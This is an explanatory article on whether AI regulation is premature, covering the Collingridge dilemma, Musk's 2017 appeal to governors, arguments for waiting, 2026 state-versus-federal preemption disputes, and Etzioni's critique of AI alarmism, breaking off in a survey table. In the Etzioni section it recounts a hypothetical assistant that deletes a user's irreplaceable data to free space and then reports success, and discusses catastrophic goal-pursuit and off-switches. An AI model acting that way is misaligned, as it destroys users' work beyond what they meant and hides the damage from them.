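# Whether AI regulation is premature: the case for waiting, the critique of AI alarmism, and the choice between state and federal rules

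## What AI regulation is, and what it means to call it premature

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the body of binding rules on how people build, sell and use AI systems. It includes safety standards for driverless cars as well as laws on the largest language models. In the primer *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the law professor Calo (2017) treats AI as an umbrella term for techniques that approximate some part of human or animal cognition with machines, and warns that the lack of a stable definition complicates making policy for it. Ethics codes that companies write for themselves are not binding, because a company that drops its own code faces no penalty. Calo expects the industry to prefer codes to laws for that reason.

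Calo searched for congressional hearings on AI and found none before 2016. As of October 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Addicting Info's explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?*, and the states had written laws of their own. The dispute is over whether these state laws, and the federal ones under discussion, are premature. People who call them premature can mean different things by the word, and often have different kinds of rule in mind.

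### Kinds of rule

Some AI rules govern how models are developed, and others govern how they are used. A development rule applies to whoever trains a model, whatever the model is later used for. Such rules usually target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a proposal by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, would have developers check before release whether such a model could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon. A use rule applies to whoever puts AI to work in a particular setting. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave autonomous vehicle safety as his example in *How to regulate artificial intelligence* (2017), an opinion piece in The Community Voice.

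"Frontier" models are hard to define. Laws often identify them by the amount of computation used in training, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest starting with that measure. But they concede that better data and algorithms can also produce a leading model, and that their own definition is too imprecise for a regulator to use.

Rules also differ in when they apply. An ex ante rule imposes a duty before any harm occurs, like the check before release. An ex post rule provides a remedy afterwards, such as a lawsuit or a penalty. Etzioni's proposal that "My A.I. did it" should not excuse anyone from the law is ex post, because it applies only after someone has done wrong. When a rule applies is separate from when lawmakers pass it. Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017) observe in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* that the rules on food, drugs, cars and airlines typically came after something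 had gone badly wrong. Yet many of those rules are ex ante. A drug company, for example, must run its trials before it sells the drug. To call a rule premature is to object to when it is passed, but most of this criticism is directed at ex ante rules, because they impose costs whether or not the harm would ever have occurred.

Regulations also differ in the tool they use. Etzioni's rule that an AI system must reveal that it is not human is a disclosure rule. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in the House of Representatives, includes a testing rule that would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Under licensing, which Anderljung and colleagues consider as an option, a developer would need an authority's permission to release a frontier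 model, and perhaps to train one. Liability lets the developer proceed without permission but makes it pay for any damage that results.

Some of these tools require lawmakers to know much more than others, so a licence can be premature at a time when a label is not. Lawmakers can require a label on a chatbot with little understanding of how it works, but a licensing authority has to know what a safe model looks like to decide whether to approve one.

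### Four claims in one word

When Doug Ducey, then governor of Arizona, heard a call for AI rules in 2017, he objected to regulating "before we know exactly what we're dealing with", as KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports. His objection, that nobody knows what the technology can do, would hold against a given rule if nobody could measure or forecast what models do well enough to write that rule's terms. Anderljung and colleagues largely share the premise. They hold that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape notice, but conclude that regulators should assume the next generation of models might have them. Not knowing what AI can do therefore doesn't settle whether to regulate now, because the answer also depends on whether acting too early or too late would do more harm.

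A different claim is that the harms are unproven. A harm is unproven if neither a record of injuries nor a well-understood mechanism ties AI to it, so the claim may hold for some harms and not others. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the "singularity", the point at which machines far surpass people and progress escapes human control, is too speculative to justify across-the-board limits on AI development. But the essay also supports a pause on autonomous weapons and cites strong evidence that computers and AI are destroying jobs.

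Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, is a difficult case because no one would survive an extinction caused by AI to record it. Any evidence has to be indirect, such as lesser accidents, experiments, and arguments about how AI could cause such harm. Much of the dispute is about how much weight to give this evidence.

Someone could accept both the capabilities and the harms and still say that nobody knows the right remedy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this argument in an interview, *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017). He reasoned that a regulation either changes something in the world or applies to nothing and has no point, and he asked, "Tell me, what behavior do you want to change, Elon?" The claim that nobody knows the right remedy is true if nobody can name the conduct a rule should change, or if every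 proposed rule would do more harm than it prevents.

Last, "premature" can mean that the wrong lawmaker is acting. A person may think that AI needs rules today and still object when a state legislature writes them. That objection holds if some other body has more authority, knowledge or reach, and if that body is going to act. People who make the objection tend to leave out the second condition. If Congress never acts, a state law that is premature because Congress ought to go first will always be premature.

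These are worth separating because waiting helps with some more than others. A few years' delay will show what today's models can do, though newer models will exist by then. It may also reveal harms. It will produce a remedy only if someone works on one in the meantime, and it has no bearing on whether California or the federal government should legislate.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic statement of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change it (quoted in Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young and easy to change, people know too little about its consequences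 to justify changing it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Collingridge's illustration was the motor car in 1908. That July, the MP Harold Cox complained in the House of Commons that fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed road surfaces (Hansard, 1908). He asked the government to consider banning from public roads any vehicle capable of more than fifteen miles an hour. Anyone could see the dust, but the harms that mattered in the end were air pollution, lead in petrol and the drain on oil. By the time people understood them, whole economies depended on cars.

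Collingridge argued that technologies get harder to change because they come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, puts more weight on politics, arguing that once a technology is widely used, constituencies form with an interest in keeping it as it is. John Hickenlooper, then governor of Colorado, said much the same about AI to National Public Radio in 2017. KPBS quotes him as saying that once government gets round to regulating, "it means taking away something from somebody who's already got it".

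Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, because he did not think better forecasting would be enough. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and undo it without great expense, and society should keep several technical options available so that it never relies on just one. Laws can become entrenched just as technologies can, so his advice is a reason to avoid laws that are hard to repeal as well as products that are hard to recall.

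Croy found a flaw in this argument, which is that flexibility costs money and nobody can say how much of it to buy without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. Croy also thought the dilemma was too stark, because people's knowledge of most technologies falls somewhere between total ignorance and hindsight. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could foresee far more about it than they could about the petrol car in 1908.

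The historical record partly supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits the United States and other industrial democracies with remarkable success at limiting environmental and safety risks over about forty years. New machines often cause harm in familiar ways, as with an exhaust gas, whose chemistry is the same whatever engine emits it. Some dangerous technologies, especially nuclear power, are confined to a few facilities whose operators can build in layers of precaution. The article counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases.

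AI seems to belong in both groups. AI as a whole is a loose family of techniques with uses everywhere, which makes it close to a textbook hard case. Training frontier models looks more like the reactor, since few companies can afford it. That similarity may no longer hold once a finished model spreads, which Anderljung and colleagues warn can happen fast.

Both sides of the debate can cite the Collingridge dilemma, which doesn't settle whether to regulate early or wait. Supporters of permissionless innovation, the view that new technology should be allowed by default and corrected only when harm appears, emphasize how little anyone knows about a technology early on, while those who want rules sooner emphasize how hard it is to change later. Some of the latter use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting too long for strong evidence.

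### Who can make the rules in the United States

Congress can pass laws for the whole country. Federal agencies can make and enforce rules only within the powers Congress has given them, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can regulate software that flies an airliner but cannot regulate a chatbot. Each state can pass laws about what happens within its borders unless federal law prevents it. The National Governors Association's *Governors Discuss Artificial Intelligence Risks and Regulatory Priorities* says that states are taking the lead on AI, with no overarching federal rules in place.

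Preemption means that federal law displaces state law, to varying degrees. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter, as with the minimum wage, which many states set above the federal figure. A federal ceiling stops states from going further. For example, Congress has barred states from setting their own safety standard for a feature of new cars that a federal standard already covers. Congress can also suspend state laws for a fixed time, which is called a moratorium in the AI debate.

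The Great American AI Act, written by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would do something of this kind. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so whether a state's law stays in force could depend on whether it regulates developing a model or using one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that one safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Whether anyone but Congress can displace state law is a disputed constitutional question. The privacy group EPIC maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports.

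### Elon Musk's appeal to the governors

On 15 July 2017 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told a meeting of US governors in Providence, Rhode Island, that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". He was answering Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada, who had asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs.

In the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, Musk began by describing how regulation normally comes about. Bad things happen, the public protests, and after many years the government sets up an agency over the industry's opposition. Musk thought this process was tolerable for car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, which hurt some people without threatening society as a whole. He argued that AI could threaten all of society, so by the time government reacted it would be too late. He also argued that a company that slows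 down on its own loses to its rivals and has to explain itself to its shareholders, so only a regulator can make every company pause at once. Musk compared this to the FAA, which hardly anyone wants to abolish, and also said that he was against overregulation.

Ducey objected in the questions afterwards. Rose Law Group Reporter's *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement* reports that he was also unsure what policymakers could do beyond pushing for a slowdown, so his objection covered remedies as well as capabilities. Musk replied that a new agency should first gain insight into AI, make sure it understood the situation, and only then write rules. Aguirre and colleagues, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, complained that news reports had overlooked this part of Musk's answer.

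Musk's proposal that an agency start by gathering information is a fair answer to people who say that government doesn't yet know enough. But he also wanted regulators to hold companies back until the regulators were convinced that it was safe to proceed. That amounts to licensing, and Ducey's objection still applies to it, because in 2017 nobody could have said what would convince the regulators.

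Robotics and AI researchers soon objected. Two days later Brooks told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he would rather talk about regulating the self-driving system in Musk's Teslas, as Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reports. Etzioni opened his opinion piece with Musk's plea to regulate AI "before it's too late" and called the talk of an existential threat "an alarmist view that confuses A.I. science with science fiction". He then proposed three rules for AI.

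## The case for waiting

Etzioni rejected Musk's warning but still wanted rules for AI, while others who rejected it wanted lawmakers to hold back. In a December 2018 exchange in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, Etzioni argued for regulating AI's uses, and Andrea O'Sullivan and Adam Thierer argued for leaving most of them alone. *Counterpoint* (O'Sullivan and Thierer, 2018) sets out most of the arguments that people still use for waiting, and Thierer has continued to restate them.

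O'Sullivan and Thierer ask policymakers to choose between two defaults, the precautionary principle and permissionless innovation. The precautionary principle is the view that protection against serious harm should not wait for proof, and in their account it leads to limits or bans before any harm appears. Permissionless innovation, in their version, leaves courts, existing regulators and competitors to deal with what goes wrong. They want it as the default but would allow "targeted, limited, legal measures for truly hard problems", and they name killer robots and police profiling software as candidates. A 2025 commentary posted as R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* states Thierer's test for an exception more narrowly, requiring a concrete and near-term threat.

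The AI they described in 2018 helped doctors with diagnoses and sorted restaurant photos for Yelp. They thought self-directing AI was still far away, but only some of their arguments depend on that assumption.

### The unseen cost of delay

A regulator can err by allowing something harmful or by holding back something useful. The public notices a harmful product, but people who die because a useful one was delayed seldom know it could have saved them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, an attack on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), quotes a former head of the agency who said that hearings criticizing drug approvals were too frequent to count, but who could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug. Officials in that position have a strong reason to ask for more data. This is a good argument even without an estimate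 of how many people died because of delays.

O'Sullivan and Thierer claim that FDA "dithering" over misoprostol, a drug that prevents stomach ulcers, caused up to 15,000 deaths in the early 1980s. The number matches a calculation in *Deadly Overcaution*. Ulcers from aspirin and similar painkillers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year. Misoprostol reportedly prevented 94% of these ulcers, and the FDA took nine and a half months to review it. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 7,400 to 14,900 deaths, which the article reports as 8,000 to 15,000.

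The claim is weak. The FDA approved misoprostol in December 1988, so the date is wrong, and the review was quick for a time when the average was over 32 months. The calculation also relies on the assumptions that every patient at risk would have taken the drug and that preventing ulcers prevents deaths at the same rate. *Deadly Overcaution* calls its figure inexact and grants that misoprostol might never reach everyone who could benefit. If one patient in ten had taken it, the top figure would fall from 15,000 to about 1,500. The 15,000 figure is therefore an upper limit, and probably far above the true number.

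Streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, is a better example of the same point. It cut deaths in hospital by 18%, and the FDA took two years to approve it. The article estimates that the drug would save 11,000 lives a year. That figure also assumes that every patient gets the drug, but it is at least based on a reduction in deaths.

The best reply is the history of thalidomide, which *Deadly Overcaution* also tells. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey withheld approval of the sedative while she looked into reports of nerve damage. In the meantime, doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects, which the United States largely escaped. Her delay protected Americans from a harm that nobody had yet identified, so delay can have unseen benefits as well as unseen costs.

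### The driverless-car model

O'Sullivan and Thierer's main example is the driverless car. Human drivers killed about 40,000 Americans in 2016, and driverless cars might cut road deaths by up to 90%. They cite a model in which a 5% regulatory delay leads to 15,500 additional deaths and a 25% delay leads to 112,400.

The model comes from Thierer and Watney (2016), in *Comment on the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, a submission from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had suggested that it might approve driverless cars before sale, much as the FAA approves aircraft. Thierer and Watney saw the FAA as a warning, because its certification typically takes three to five years and took eight for the Boeing 787. Musk later held up the agency as an example to follow.

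They drew an S-shaped curve for the share of miles that driverless cars would cover, starting in 2017 and levelling off at 95% thirty years later. For a 25% delay, they slowed adoption to three-quarters of its original speed, so that it took forty years instead of thirty. They then calculated the deaths for each curve and subtracted one total from the other. They assumed that human drivers kill 1.106 people per hundred million miles throughout, and that driverless cars start out twice as safe as human drivers and end up ten times as safe. They also assumed that total driving grows by 2% a year and that each driverless car covers one and a half times the miles of an ordinary one.

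| Slowdown in adoption | Years to full adoption | Extra deaths in total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31 | 15,500 | 500 |
| 10% | 33 | 34,600 | 1,050 |
| 25% | 40 | 112,400 | 2,800 |
| 50% | 60 | 378,500 | 6,300 |

The yearly averages, which are simple division, matter because O'Sullivan and Thierer leave out the time spans. They also write that delay would mean "tens of thousands of needless deaths each year", but no result in the model comes close to that rate.

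A more serious problem is that Thierer and Watney assume the size of the delay. They say it is impossible to predict exactly how much premarket approval would slow adoption, so they tried several values. Their model estimates the effects of a delay but doesn't show that regulation would cause one. It also doesn't account for the possibility that regulation could save lives. NHTSA had suggested that approval might speed up public acceptance. That is plausible, given that more than half of Americans said they would refuse to ride in a driverless car in a 2017 poll that O'Sullivan and Thierer themselves cite.

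In 2016 there was little evidence that the cars were safe. Thierer and Watney relied partly on the record of Tesla's Autopilot, which had one American death in 222 million miles. Human drivers would have averaged about 2.5 deaths over that distance. But even if Autopilot had been as dangerous as a human driver, there would have been about a 30% chance of one death or none. Thierer and Watney admitted that the sample was too small to be reliable.

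*Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) reports that Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, claimed in October 2025 to have 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and no deaths. On that measure its cars are about eleven times as safe as human drivers, which is better than the model assumed even for the end of the thirty years. Using that figure in the model would increase the estimated harm from any given delay. But Waymo reported these numbers itself, and a reduction in serious injuries may not mean an equal reduction in deaths. Given the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to provide strong evidence that its death rate is lower.

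The rollout has gone worse than they assumed. Kevin Frazier and Thierer (2026), in the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, count only ten American cities that have authorized driverless cars. Premarket approval can't be the reason, because NHTSA would have needed a new statute to impose it. Reason's *Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a bill that would be the first federal statute on the cars' safety, but it had passed only a House subcommittee, by 12 votes to 11.

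Frazier and Thierer still blame policy. In 2017, Congress failed to pass two bills that would have created a federal framework for driverless cars and overridden some state rules, and more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer concede that the bills would not have prevented all of those deaths, but it is hard to say that they would have prevented many, since nobody in 2017 had good evidence that the cars were ready. They also regret that Congress did not legislate, which makes driverless cars an odd example for a general case against early laws.

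Independent research supports putting automated vehicles on the road before they are perfect. In RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared 500 scenarios and found that earlier deployment could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time, because the cars would improve faster. They argue against requiring near-perfection, which is only one way a rule can be too strict.

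### Comparing AI with people

In *Regulating AI*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman offers six principles. Regulators should weigh AI's benefits against its risks, and should compare AI "with humans, not to the Almighty". Lawmakers should remove rules that already hold AI back, such as obstacles to building data centres, though Furman thinks a patchwork of state laws could be a larger obstacle. Existing regulators should oversee any new rules in their own fields, rather than a new super-regulator. Rules should not protect today's leading companies from competition. Finally, some problems call for remedies other than regulation, such as training, wage subsidies and taxes if AI puts people out of work.

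Furman compares AI with people but doesn't require it to match human performance before it goes into use, because AI is more convenient and likely to improve faster than people do. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier, a security expert, quotes an objection to this kind of reasoning, which is that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by pointing out that people would die of cancer anyway. He finds both arguments compelling.

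The comparison with human performance is most useful where people already do the job and their mistakes are recorded, as with driving. It is less useful for judging a model that might help a non-expert make a biological weapon, because there is no comparable human record.

Furman also argues against too extreme a version of the precautionary principle. He describes it as delaying AI until it is "proven absolutely safe", and then notes that cost-benefit analysis is the better approach almost by definition. That is true against his version, but a rule that developers must test a model for specific dangers before release wouldn't require anything close to absolute safety. It could pass a cost-benefit test if the dangers were likely or large enough.

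Others demand evidence more bluntly. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has called for AI policy based on evidence, and Frazier and Thierer write that "real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance". Individual crashes can provide such results for driverless cars, but the demand is harder to meet for a harm that would be enormous the first time it happened.

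### Whether existing law is enough

O'Sullivan and Thierer argue that AI is already regulated. People injured by a faulty system can sue under product liability, tort or contract law, alone or in a class action. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can pursue unfair and deceptive practices. The FDA oversees AI in medicine, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees automated trading. Thierer told a House subcommittee in 2024 that Congress should first take stock of the powers that 436 federal departments already have. He wanted regulators to judge what AI systems do rather than how companies build them.

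Nathan Leamer, who runs the industry campaign group Build American AI, made a similar argument in a November 2025 TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana. He argued that laws on fraud and product liability can handle AI's harms, so companies should move fast and courts should deal with problems later.

Economic theory offers some support for waiting. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, find that theorists prefer liability to advance bans when nobody knows how a technology will develop. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, and it usually knows more about its product than a regulator does. Bryan and Teodoridis would keep advance restrictions for "specific, foreseeable, and preventable harms".

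But liability deters only if a victim can trace the harm to a company that can pay for it. A large enough disaster would bankrupt any developer, and a developer can't lose more than it has. The early nuclear industry had this problem, and Congress dealt with it by subsidizing liability insurance for the industry.

Another problem with the argument is that its supporters want to widen the exemptions from the lawsuits they rely on to control AI. O'Sullivan and Thierer ask lawmakers to "retain and expand" the immunity of intermediaries for what other people do with their services. In 2024 Thierer added that Section 230, the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, would ideally cover new AI systems. Such immunity need not protect a company whose product is defective, but it could protect one whose product helps somebody else commit fraud, and misuse is a large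 part of what worries people about AI. Bryan and Teodoridis warn that companies with a lot to gain from a breakthrough and no liability for harm will race to market regardless of safety.

### Rules that fix the wrong target

Laws take years to write, and AI changes in the meantime. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that the first draft of the European Union's AI Act, from early 2021, ran to more than 100 pages but never used the words "large language model" or "generative". Lawmakers at the time worried mostly about discrimination and surveillance, but by 2024 their main concern was generative AI. Early state laws were even narrower. Illinois, for instance, passed a law in 2019 on AI that evaluates job interviews.

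A rule that misses its target may do very little, but it can also do harm. Bryan and Teodoridis give the example of nuclear power. Engineers in the 1950s were working on dozens of reactor types, but by 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules favoured the same designs. The industry settled on light water reactors, which even experts of the time did not consider the most promising for efficiency or safety. Bryan and Teodoridis fear that a limit on the size of AI models could backfire similarly, because there is growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to understand and to align with their users' intentions.

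Thierer and Watney found that old rules were hindering driverless cars. They quote an industry advocate who counted 286 references to human drivers in the federal vehicle standards and estimated that a fully driverless car would violate more than a third of them.

This is the hardest argument for waiting to dismiss, but it applies to some rules more than others. It is a strong argument against banning a particular design or limiting model size, but a weaker one against a duty to test a model and report the results, because the law need not list every danger in advance. Lawmakers can also revise what they write, as the EU did when it added general-purpose models to its AI Act before adopting it in 2024. Waiting won't fix the 286 references to human drivers either, because that requires amending the standards. Bryan and Teodoridis themselves ask for nimble rules that set goals and leave the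 methods open.

### Talent, investment and China

O'Sullivan and Thierer expect countries with strict rules to lose engineers and companies to more permissive ones, a pattern they call "global innovation arbitrage". They credit America's lead in technology partly to the federal government's hands-off approach to the internet in the 1990s. In 2024 Thierer told Congress that 18 of the 25 largest digital companies were American and that it was hard to name any from Europe.

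Europe does lag in AI, but regulation is only one possible reason. Furman also thinks EU rules have slowed AI there, but he mentions America's deeper capital markets and its immigration first. The study he cites on the rules' effect looks at the EU's privacy law and venture investment, so it is indirect evidence about AI rules. Moving abroad may not help a company much. In the TechCrunch report, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders note that AI companies already comply with the tougher European rules.

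Competition with China has become the more common form of the argument. Josh Vlasto, co-founder of the political fund Leading the Future, told TechCrunch that a patchwork of state laws will "slow us in the race against China". Frazier and Thierer add that China was once far behind in driverless cars and has now caught up. They attribute this to China treating the cars as a strategic industry, with national policies and local experiments that don't conflict with them. That is a reason for America to have consistent rules, but it is little help in deciding how strict they should be. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, says the country can strengthen AI safety without losing the race (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026).

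### Rules that protect large companies

Unlike a start-up, a large company can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and paperwork over many products. *Deadly Overcaution* suggests that skill in dealing with the FDA accounts for a good part of what established drug companies are worth. Furman cites medieval guilds and the laws that make hospitals prove a need before they expand. He fears that a licensing body for AI would become a gatekeeper, or that big companies would capture it and make it serve them instead of the public. Furman writes that "it should raise red flags" when technology giants promote regulation enthusiastically.

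Lawmakers can reduce this danger by exempting small companies. The RAISE Act, which the New York legislator Alex Bores sponsored, requires safety plans only from large AI labs. An exemption does less to protect the few companies just big enough to be covered, which must compete with far richer ones.

Some in the industry also fund opposition to regulation. By November 2025, Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million, with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and was campaigning for a national policy that would override state laws. If one part of the industry asks for rules and another spends heavily to stop them, a company's support for a rule is poor evidence of who gains from it, and the rule's terms are a better guide.

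### Officials and industry groups in late 2026

Vice President JD Vance voiced the same suspicion in September 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had just called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had acknowledged serious risks. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, quotes Vance as feeling "a little bit weird" that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them". He called it "a bit of a Trojan horse". According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), Vance did not explain what he thought the companies hoped to gain.

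Within days Vance had largely withdrawn the charge against Amodei. He said on the All-In podcast that people who knew Amodei found him earnest and that "it's not about regulatory capture", according to Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). His new complaint was "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." He also wanted Anthropic to share defensive tools with companies that feared its newest models could help hackers. The request for tools is reasonable whatever one thinks of regulation, but telling one company to stop is open to Musk's objection about losing to rivals.

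Vance accepts some regulation of AI. PBS News' *Vance says Americans should not be scared of AI* (2026) reports that the administration is concerned about AI and wants to regulate it "smartly", and that Vance wanted Congress and the White House to agree on how. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports that at the end of September he dismissed fears of a "Skynet" that seizes nuclear weapons, but warned that frontier models already pose significant cybersecurity risks. Soon afterwards, according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026), he compared the excitement over AI and the attempts to regulate it to the official response to COVID-19. His remarks amount to distrust of hasty rules and of the people asking for rules, though he accepts that some of the dangers are real.

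President Donald Trump went further, calling the recent concerns a "hoax" and efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026). Sunil quotes him as writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Unlike O'Sullivan and Thierer, who want to rely on courts and agencies until more is known, Trump would rely on his own judgement.

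The industry's campaigners have directed most of their effort at the states. Vlasto complained to TechCrunch about laws from "people who don't necessarily have the technical expertise". Frazier and Thierer counted over 1,500 AI proposals pending across the country in April 2026. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models, so on this point the case for waiting includes a request for legislation. Leamer confirmed that Build American AI would support overriding state laws even if Congress put no AI-specific consumer protections in their place.

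## Oren Etzioni's case against AI alarmism, and the replies

The case for waiting is stronger if the warnings of human extinction are wrong, because even a small chance of extinction could justify burdensome rules. Etzioni has argued since 2014 that these warnings are alarmist. He also wants the government to regulate many uses of AI, so a general dislike of regulation can't explain his view.

Etzioni is a computer scientist at the University of Washington. He ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up to pursue AI for the common good. He has written about AI with his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, according to *We need “AI guardians” that adhere to human law and values* (2016), a post from the university's computer science department. *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes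 that he also co-wrote a 1994 paper that became one of the most-read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety.

In his 2017 opinion piece in The Community Voice, Etzioni disagreed with Musk about how fast AI is progressing and what it would do to humanity. The arrival date of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, wouldn't matter if machines would be harmless however intelligent they became. If superintelligence could be dangerous but is a long way off, there is less reason to worry today, but that argument weakens as AI improves. Etzioni has argued since 2014 both that AI would be harmless and that superintelligence is far off, and by 2020 he was relying mostly on the argument about timing.

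### Intelligence and autonomy

In a 2014 essay, Etzioni wrote that the popular dystopian vision of AI is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as comparing an AI that acts for its own purposes to a calculator that starts making its own calculations. He thought the confusion came from people's fear of becoming irrelevant. He added that AI was at a very early stage, since no program could pass a fourth-grade science test.

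He developed the point with his father in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, their 2017 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. The Etzionis argued that machines, however smart, "have no goals or motivations of their own," so they have no restrained desires to act on, as a released prisoner or an unsupervised teenager might. They found it hard to see, for example, why driverless cars would unite to march on Washington.

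In *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, Etzioni (2017) drew a two-by-two table of intelligence and autonomy. Teenagers drinking on a Saturday night have a lot of autonomy and little intelligence. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, is the reverse. It can choose a move, but it can't decide to play a different game, and it doesn't know that it won. Computer viruses are unintelligent but dangerous because they can copy themselves between machines. Etzioni applied the same reasoning to weapons. He feared weapons that decide to kill without a person's approval, but thought that intelligent weapons might kill fewer civilians by mistake.

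The table shows that a system can be intelligent without being autonomous, but not that AI systems will stay that way. Engineers can add autonomy, and companies have good reason to want it, because a program that can finish a long job unsupervised saves more labour than one that needs constant instructions. The virus example is also less reassuring than Etzioni intended. A computer virus has no desires, yet it can do enormous damage because somebody built it to act without further instructions. An intelligent program with the same freedom could presumably do more damage.

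Etzioni himself gave a good example of how a machine without goals of its own could cause harm. He asked his audience to imagine telling a digital assistant to reduce the space used on his hard drive. The assistant does exactly what he asked by deleting a dataset that took him years to assemble and every copy of a funding proposal, then reports that it has saved a lot of space. He blamed the assistant's lack of common sense, and said common sense had been one of the hardest things to give a machine.

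Many of the people he calls alarmists worry about something close to this. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016) worried about people giving an objective to a system more intelligent than themselves, because its behaviour would be unpredictable and the results might be irreversible. They wrote that the danger need not come from a machine that becomes conscious and malevolent. Since a person supplies the goal, as in the hard-drive example, saying that machines have no goals of their own does not answer their concern.

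Etzioni could reply that the assistant causes harm because it is stupid, and that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would surely know he wanted to keep his data. That may well be true, but a machine could know what someone wants and still not act on it, as a con artist does with a victim. Whether a capable AI system does what its users mean depends on how its developers train it, and nobody can settle that by defining intelligence and autonomy separately.

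Some of Etzioni's own proposals also suggest that he saw a problem here. In the lecture he called for an "impregnable" off switch on every AI system, a precaution that a calculator doesn't need. The 2017 essay warned that driverless cars might notice other drivers breaking the speed limit and learn to do the same. Those cars would be behaving in a way their designers hadn't intended, even though they had no motives. The Etzionis wanted other AI systems, which they called AI Guardians, to supervise such machines, with humans in charge of both. They admitted that they knew of no way to build a perfect system.

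The autonomy argument is therefore a good answer to the idea that intelligence alone makes a machine want to rule, but a poor one to the idea that a very capable system could do catastrophic damage while pursuing a goal someone gave it.

### The survey of AI researchers

Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* reports Etzioni's view in 2016 that AI had a long way to go before people should worry about turning the world over to machines. Much of the public worry came from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Etzioni complained that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of researchers, and then ran his own survey.

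He asked the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. He got these answers:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Within 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

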